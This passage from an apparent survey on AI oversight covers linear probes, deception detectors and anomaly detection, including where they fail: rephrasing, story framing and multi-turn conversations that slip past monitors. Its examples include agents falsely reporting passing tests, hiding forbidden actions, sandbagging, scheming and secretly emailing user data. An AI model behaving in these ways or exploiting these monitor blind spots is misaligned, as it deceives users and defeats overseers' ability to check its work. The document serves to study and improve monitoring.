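
The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor had a lower weighted error rate than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defences for Anthropic's Claude models, offers an explanation for why such combinations work. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers.

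The cascade passes any text that the probe scores below $\tau_1$ without sending it to the monitor. If 10% of attacks score below $\tau_1$, the cascade misses at least 10% of attacks, however good the monitor is.

### Stakes, competence and the text

The score is more useful for deciding how much doubt to tolerate than for deciding when to call a person. A high score doesn't mean the model is struggling, so an agent that called a person at every high score would interrupt a lot of competent work.

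Stakes can also depend on facts outside the text. Looking up a share price is routine, but it becomes high-stakes if a trading firm will act on the result. Cases like this caused many misses in the tool-use test set.

Where the stakes appear in the text, a probe may be little more than a low-compute way to extract them. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied this for two other problems, detecting whether a model had given in to a user's hint and whether it had obeyed a planted instruction. They trained some monitors on the model's original computation and others on replays of the same conversation with altered wording or formatting. Access to the original improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best replay. For stakes, it hardly matters if a probe only recovers what is in the text, because the overseer wants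 an accurate reading of the text. The worry is that the probe responds to topic or tone instead.

### Topic, tone and trigger words

McKenzie and colleagues found errors in their probe by testing it on prompts they wrote by hand. The probe flagged a harmless story about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency". Joking about a dangerous request, or putting it after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona, sometimes lowered the score the probe gave it.

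The most damaging evidence comes from probes for malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained these probes on several models and reached more than 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. The probes did far worse on new datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-70B recognised only 0.5% of the malicious requests in the HarmBench collection. A simple classifier based on word counts had usually reached over 95% on the original datasets, so the probes' high accuracy there was no evidence that they had learned what harm is.

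Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so a request for a bomb recipe became one for a bread recipe. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same texts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which shows that the probes had learned how malicious requests tend to be worded.

The training data made this mistake likely. The harmless examples came from collections of ordinary instructions and the malicious ones from collections of attacks, so a probe could separate them by style alone. The models classified nearly all the requests correctly when asked directly, which suggests that better training data might produce better probes.

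Several later studies tested this with matched texts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, someone asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and in the other version the notes are stage money. Probes still worked, and they improved with the size of the model. For pairs of true and false facts, with a million labels, AUROC rose from 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 on one with 72 billion. The best achievable error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$, followed

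$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the largest about 240.

Probes trained on unmatched data perform worse when the harmful and harmless requests share a topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, where their AUROC was at least 0.996. On 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At thresholds set on the original data, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in these pairs. They still ranked the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs.

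A probe can score each harmful request above its harmless partner even when no single threshold separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful request about fireworks scores 5 and its harmless partner scores 3. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one about malware, because topic changes the scores more than harm does. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the three models that Schwarz tried.

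*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applied the same remedy to probes for prompt injection. Adding a clean twin of each attack to the training data cut false alarms on such twins from 59% to 17%. However, it also lowered one measure of detection from 89% to 58% in applications new to the classifier.

Even without matched pairs, probes can pick up more than a prompt's wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on types of prompt they hadn't been trained on. On a second collection, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded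 harmful.

The high-stakes probe probably also responds to a mixture of meaning and surface cues. Its training pairs matched in style and length, which removes the crudest shortcut in Wang and colleagues' data, and it far outperformed a word-count classifier on the realistic test sets. But paired prompts can still differ in topic, as with pollution and composting. A stricter test would keep the topic and wording fixed and change only the consequences, for example by requesting the same database command for a test copy and for the live records.

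### Long inputs and other changes in use

A probe also has to work on inputs unlike its training texts. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that could approach a million tokens, with requests for cyberattacks hidden among code repositories.

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Attention pooling degrades more slowly as prompts get longer. If $n$ other tokens share the same attention score, one token gets half the total weight only if its score is higher by $\ln n$. That gap is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 13.7 for 900,000, and training on short prompts does little to encourage such a large gap. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of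 the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
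| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new pooling rule but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach solved the other two problems, multi-turn attacks and disguised attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. In the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as a story. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over two-fifths of the disguised ones. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash also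 missed many.

Google nevertheless used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues experimented only with user prompts. They did not test whether a probe could flag a model's own work partway through a task, when an agent would need to stop.

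## Probes for deception

Probes for deception classify the model's own statements, which are hard to label. A person can read a request and decide whether a mistake would do serious harm, but a false statement in a transcript could be a mistake, role-play or a lie, depending on what the model believes and is trying to do.

### Kinds of falsehood

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed when three failed. If it misread the log and believes its own report, the report is an error. If the user asked it to play a dishonest contractor, the report is an instructed lie. The report could also be a habit, formed because training so often rewarded reports of success. If the agent knows about the failures and hides them so that nobody will check its work, the report is strategic deception.

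*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares habitual deception, which it calls conditioned deception, to an opossum playing dead. To distinguish habitual from strategic deception, a researcher would have to vary what the listener seems to know and see whether the agent's report changes.

A model can deceive without making a false statement. The agent that copied code from a forbidden folder and left this out of its report said nothing untrue. A probe that checks whether a model believes its own statements could miss such omissions. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) raises this problem for statements that are true but misleading.

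The trivia questions in earlier sections mostly produce errors. The main test sets for deception probes contain other kinds of falsehood:

| Test set | What the model does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed Deception | Deceives because the prompt says to | Instructed lie |
| Sandbagging | Underperforms on certain tasks, as told | Instructed lie |
| Roleplaying, AI Liar | Plays a character with a reason to lie | Role-play |
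| Insider Trading | Plays a trading bot that hides its use of a tip from its boss | Role-play, perhaps strategic |
| MASK | Speaks for a person or company under pressure to lie, or writes disinformation | Role-play or instructed lie |
| Harm Pressure | Answers a hazardous question wrongly, or denies knowing the answer | Known falsehood, perhaps a form of refusal |
| Gender Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to do so | Trained lie, perhaps conditioned |

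The "perhaps" entries matter because a model may not take its situation seriously. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must tell the president whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it added stage directions about its posture and gaze, so it was probably writing fiction. In an early version of Harm Pressure, Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The results below therefore mostly concern instructed lies and role-play.

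### The strategic-deception probe

The best-known probe of this type comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Its training data pair simple facts with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers supply the same model reply for both instructions and leave out its last five tokens, so the text stops before it becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the". Because only the instruction differs, the probe learns how the instruction changes the hidden states.

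The researchers then tested the probe on longer scenarios, including insider trading and sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the probe's AUROC on such datasets as above 0.96. The original study also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

That recall depended on a calibration error. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the harmless replies, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. When they calibrated on the replies' average scores instead, recall fell to 73.2%.

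Pooling tokens across replies can make a threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring between −1 and 1, and two more harmless replies have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The ten high-scoring tokens are only 0.02% of the total, so the threshold that 99% of tokens fall below is under 1. Both short replies exceed it, and the false positive rate is 2% instead of the intended 1%.

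The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and role-play. In one MASK scenario, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully when a customer asked whether the company had known about software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may respond to whether a lie would suit the role. On the MASK questions about well-known facts, the probe's AUROC with Gemma 2 9B was 0.374, so honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies.

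Cooney and colleagues then tested models that had learned to lie through training. They made 13 of these "model organisms" and kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that pass, so that guessing scores 0.5.

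| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The 2025 probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the loss came from a threshold that no longer fitted. The probe also did poorly when the original models were prompted to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored higher on the trained lies, at 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had selected for lies that show in the reasoning. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that in a separate lie-detection competition, a small judge model reading transcripts worked well on most forms of deception, partly because it could use context that probes cannot.

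Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors, including probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. It is unknown whether this is also true of trained lies.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better choice of training data could produce a general deception probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The result was similar on Llama-3.3-70B, where the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

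These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The result shows that changing "deceptive" in an instruction to, say, "conceal how you know things" can matter more than collecting another set of facts. It doesn't show that layers are unimportant in general, because the experiments included dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers on Gemma.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

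| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The 2025 instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on held-out examples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A universal probe gained 0.032, while matching the probe to the dataset gained 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes. With 16 candidates, some will do well by luck, especially on AI Liar, which has only 54 examples. At that size, chance alone can easily shift an AUROC by 0.07.

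When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so luck can't fully explain which probe does best on a dataset. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the 2025 instruction pair on 12 of the 16 datasets, but ranked among the top three probes on only eight. This suggests that matching can help when someone knows which type of deception to expect, at least when a prompt requests the deception.

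An overseer of an AI agent usually doesn't know in advance which type of deception to look for. Running all 16 probes would take little computation but would produce more false alarms. If each probe had a false positive rate of 1% and they erred independently, about 15% of honest replies would set off at least one. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes give similar scores. Even a probe matched to the type of deception can perform poorly. On sandbagging, the best type-specific probe had an AUROC of only 0.657.

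Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect the intent to deceive, since the instructions mattered far more than the facts. But the instructions also differ in tone and in the kind of role they suggest. A probe could learn those differences instead, and the false alarms on fiction are some evidence that these probes did.

### Keeping only the directions that transfer

A probe trained on one dataset of lies often fails on another, even when the hidden states contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) try to fix this by removing the directions that reflect quirks of the training data. They train their probes on role-play scenarios, using Llama-3.1-8B.

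1. Use PCA to find the 100 directions along which the training hidden states vary most.
2. For each direction, collect the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
3. Ask GPT-5-mini to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere.
4. Rate every direction twice and keep those that get the top observed score, 6, both times. This left 19.
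5. Train an ordinary probe on the same role-play data, using only those 19 directions.

The method uses no examples from the new setting. To find out how much improvement was possible, Yoo and Skapars also used labels from each new dataset to select directions.

| Directions | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
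| Selected using the new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the insider trading reports, the descriptions closed 78% of the gap between using all directions and using the new labels, but on sandbagging they closed only 25%. A third test, in which the trading bot must confirm its earlier lie, left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

So a direction that works in several settings can exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it. The evidence comes from one model and one training set, and the insider trading data contain only 61 deceptive reports. The selected directions also aren't fully specific to deception. One contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another reflects defensive, hedged wording. Honest people also deny things and hedge, a caveat included in GPT-5-mini's output, so an agent that truthfully denies an accusation could set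 off the improved probe.

### A perfect score and a shared prompt

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 12 questions in each of three subjects (geography, science and history), once honestly and once falsely. A probe trained on one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six combinations. Success on new subjects may suggest that a probe has found deception itself, but it isn't proof.

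But only the subject changed. Every lie followed the same role-play prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.0. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned this prompt template. A stronger test would include truthful answers inside the fiction game. If the probe flagged those too, it would be detecting the game rather than the lies.

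Nyoma also tried a second way of producing lies, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other, in a different family of models, had an average AUROC of 0.821, so the exact wording of the first prompt can't be the whole explanation. But both prompts ask for a falsehood as part of a game, so the probe may still be detecting that request.

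The honest prompts were shorter than the lying ones, so Nyoma padded them with neutral filler and repeated the test across model families. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that almost all the honest answers now scored above the lies. Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on prompt length or the filler had disrupted Phi-3.

In the other experiment, Nyoma took the average difference between lying and honest hidden states and added it to the hidden states in honest runs. If this direction caused lying, the model should have given plausible false answers. Instead, its answers drifted into fiction, such as "Harmony" where the correct answer was "Mercury". This would be expected if the direction mainly represented the game, but adding a large vector can also disrupt a model.

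Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *The Geometry of Lies*. They studied the part of Harm Pressure in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. With Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply contains a denial therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.12 for a standard probe.

To keep the wording from giving away the lies, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They then built a detector from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, placing the same scripted denials after each. The difference between the average hidden states for the two sets of questions gave a direction for knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

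The questions still differed, so differences in topic may have helped. The direction also shows only that the model has some piece of information, which makes a denial false but doesn't show why the model gave it. The approach is still weak as an alarm. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

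### Honest answers and answers that people would accept

Some of the most important lies would concern things that people can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI to report its beliefs about facts hidden from its developers. They call an answer honest if it is the value that the AI considers most probable given its observations $o_A$:

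$$a_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y P_A(y \mid o_A)$$

An AI could instead learn to give the answer that its evaluator would consider most probable, given the evaluator's observations $o_E$:

$$a_{\text{simulated}} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid o_E)$$

Suppose an engineer checks an AI's verdicts on 1,000 pieces of code and judges every one correctly. An honest AI and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would both get full marks, so their scores couldn't distinguish them. But if a new program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest AI reports it, while the other says the code is fine.

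The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that feedback depends only on behaviour, that the evaluator is always right during training but wrong in some other situation, and that training does not select between AIs that perform equally well. Under those conditions, training may produce the AI that predicts the evaluator. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, any AI that does as well as possible in every situation will be dishonest. The framework also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

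The theorem doesn't apply directly to probes, because a probe reads hidden states as well as behaviour. Two AIs that give the same answers could have different hidden states, which a probe might distinguish. But a similar ambiguity affects the probe's labels. If the engineer labels the same 1,000 programs, a direction for "the code is correct" and one for "the engineer would accept the code" fit the labels equally well. Training on more programs of the same kind can't show which one the probe has learned. The labels need to include cases where the two differ, which are the cases the engineer gets wrong.

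The result is only that training may produce the wrong AI. Training might still favour honest reporting because it is simpler to learn, or developers might use better tools to check answers they couldn't check before. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback based on the model's internals. A probe could supply such feedback, but someone would first have to show that it tracks belief and not just human approval.

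### Does deception look unusual?

There is a plausible reason to think that lying leaves a trace. A liar has to keep track of the truth while saying something else, and this might make the hidden states more complicated. Nyoma measured this with the residual rank, the share of a hidden-state matrix's structure that lies outside its eight strongest directions:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

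The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each direction, from largest to smallest. In the bluffing game, every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question, on both models tested. The rank stayed higher when the prompt told the model to make the lie sound natural.

Nyoma also tried to distinguish lying from being wrong. One GPT-2 model learned the right answers but gave wrong ones after a trigger word, and another learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the first model's residual rank was more than twice the second's. But the second model's training prompts had no trigger word, so the trigger may account for some of the difference.

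The models also told these lies on request. An agent that has been rewarded a thousand times for reporting "all tests passed" may no longer need any extra computation to say it. Its hidden states would be close to those from its past sessions, and its layers might settle on the answer early. Consistent with this, the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told models to hide the user's gender, but it did worse once models had learned this behaviour through training.

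Different lies may also share no internal mechanism, in which case a probe has no common direction to learn. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may find each move by ordinary search, without any internal feature that represents the attack.

A novelty detector, the subject of the next section, could still flag a deceptive plan that leads an agent into unfamiliar situations. It is much less likely to flag routine deception. If an agent's reference set consists of sessions in which it concealed its failures, the detector may instead flag an honest report of failure as unusual.

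## Using novelty to catch unforeseen misbehaviour

Training a probe for misconduct requires labelled examples, but an AI agent may misbehave in ways nobody has thought to label. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases by their novelty. Researchers learn how a model works on cases they trust, then flag any case the model handles differently.

### The right output for a different reason

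The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which explains it with a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the AI still correctly predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason. A detector that has learned the normal reason might flag the change.

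Looking for unusual processing inside a model differs from looking for unusual inputs, since a model can handle an ordinary input in a strange way, and vice versa. Suppose a model answers honestly throughout training because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise, but later gives a false answer because it judges that the lie will now succeed. The Alignment Research Center hopes that this change would show in how the model arrives at its answer, even if it has answered the same question many times before.

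Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes how to turn this into an experiment. The detector's developers get a model and a set of trusted inputs, on which they assume the model behaves normally. They may also get untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which are anomalous. Jenner notes that there is no agreed definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Most experiments therefore use a substitute, such as the distance between a new hidden state and the trusted ones, and so have the weaknesses of distance scores.

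### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that can work in two ways, and they need to know which it is using. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. A quirky model answers truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob".

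On addition questions, Bob's rule is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 26 for Alice and 12 + 14 = 36 for Bob. Another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second one, and Bob's rule is to check only for negation words such as "not" and "never". Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so the detector has to recognise when the model is using them even if its answer is correct.

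Mallen and colleagues built their detector without using any of Bob's answers.

1. Train a probe at every layer to predict the correct answers to Alice's easy questions.
2. For each question, join the outputs of all the probes into one vector.
3. Fit a mean and covariance to the vectors for Alice's easy questions, and score new questions by their Mahalanobis distance.

The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most of the tasks where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

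Such a detector could still produce many false alarms. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, Alice's hard questions between 6 and 8, and Bob's hard questions between 9 and 11. The AUROC on hard questions is 1, but a developer who trusts only the easy questions would set the threshold near 3 and flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in setting a threshold.

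The names may also have made the test too easy. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by responding to a different name.

The experiment also does not test a model whose normal method is untruthful. An AI that always predicts what its evaluator would accept uses the same mechanism on trusted and untrusted cases, so there is no change to detect. Mallen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

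### More names and a second model

EleutherAI, a research group involved in the original work, made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. Only four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted data, and the test prompts used names that were not used to fit the detectors. With Mistral 7B, the best detector fitted only to trusted cases had an average AUROC of 0.87.

A detector that could also examine the unlabelled test cases as a batch reached 0.94. It looks for directions in which the test cases vary much more than the trusted ones. If half the test cases follow Bob's rule and their hidden states lie apart from Alice's, the gap between the two groups adds variance. This could help someone search a log of past sessions for misconduct, but it is less useful for stopping an agent the first time it misbehaves, because there is no batch of similar cases yet.

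When EleutherAI repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors still worked on arithmetic but did poorly on all the other tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the results by task. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC over the detectors tried, followed by the best detector's AUROC.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
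|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91, 0.99 | 0.49, 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.58 |
| Implication and contradiction | 0.74, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Science | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.57 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.74 |
| Arithmetic (range over five tasks) | 0.86–0.96, 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97, 1.00 |

Llama's low scores on the hemisphere, implication and science questions can be explained by its training. It hadn't properly learned to answer the hard questions differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. The population questions are flawed for a separate reason, which is that nearly all the correct answers were "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones. The results on the reviews are more worrying, because Llama did change its answers for Bob and even the best detector, which a developer couldn't have identified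 in advance, scored only 0.74.

What mattered most was how far apart the two groups of hidden states were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the groups' means by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can therefore switch to a faulty rule through a change in its hidden states too small to stand out from ordinary variation.

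More elaborate descriptions of the hidden states didn't solve this. One detector used sparse features, which break a hidden state into many rarely active parts, but its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the plain Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer had a lower correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

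Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks. They think these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its research plan.

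### Seven failures left out of training

Each quirky model has only one faulty rule, and the rules are artificial. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty detection on a wider range of misbehaviour, using it to supplement a guard model, a separate model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe.

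Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of misconduct that it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. They took the prompts from an existing collection, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge the harm. They excluded seven kinds of failure from this data so they could use them for testing. The resulting benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

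| Failure | What happens in a typical case |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user hides a harmful request in a code or a fictional setting |
| Function-calling deception, missing tools | A request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant reports success |
| Function-calling deception, hidden tool use | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also secretly emails the user's data to someone |
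| Insecure code | The assistant writes code that leaves a database open to attack |
| Scheming | The assistant plans to harm the user while appearing helpful |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises the user's brilliance for asking about skipping a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly encourages the user to do something self-destructive |

The prompts in the first four test sets are unlike those in training, while the other three sets pair familiar prompts with unusual replies.

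A language model searched samples of the training data for these failures and found few matches, most of which Feng and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the search. Controlling replies had the highest share of matches in the guard model's training data, at 7.8%. The guard model also caught that failure most often, so that failure may have been less new than the others.

The experiment used two novelty scores. One is perplexity, from a language model trained on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's hidden state at the end of a conversation and its hidden states for safe training conversations. To combine a novelty score with the guard model's own score, Feng and colleagues use a weighted sum:

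$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ on distance is the largest that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the alarm goes off when the total is above 6. A conversation that the guard model scores as safe, at −3, sets off the alarm if its distance is 100, because −3 + 0.1 × 100 = 7. If its distance is 60, the total is 3 and the conversation passes.

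The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B as the guard model, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last row is calculated from the seven above it.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
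| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average reported in the paper | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model had learned to recognise. Novelty detection improved on the guard model, mainly on jailbreaks and scheming, but on the seven new failures alone, the combined monitors still caught just under 40%.

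The three worst rows are insecure code and the two kinds of function-calling deception. They matter most for agents because they involve tools and code. Feng and colleagues also tried asking a language model to rate a conversation's safety or its own uncertainty, but none of their methods reached 20% recall on any of the three.

The scheming results are also less reassuring than they look. In these transcripts, the assistant writes out its harmful plan before replying. A person reading the paper's example would recognise the problem at once, but the best monitor missed almost half of such cases.

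Perplexity works poorly on lies about tools because it averages over the whole conversation. A sycophantic reply contains many improbable words, whereas a false report of success may consist of a few ordinary ones. Adding the distance score gave the largest relative improvements on function-calling and insecure-code conversations, but these improvements started from almost nothing. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from 0% to 3.2%. When Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5-32B, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and the function-calling and insecure-code conversations lay further from it.

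### Does novelty add more than other improvements?

Adding novelty scores to a small guard model can be an alternative to using a larger one, and it takes less compute. A Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty scores had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But with the largest Gemma model, adding both scores raised recall by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suggest that their training settings may not have suited a model of that size.

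Five guard models together had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly worse than one model alone. Their scores were highly correlated, so they had the same problem as layers that agree because they make the same mistakes.

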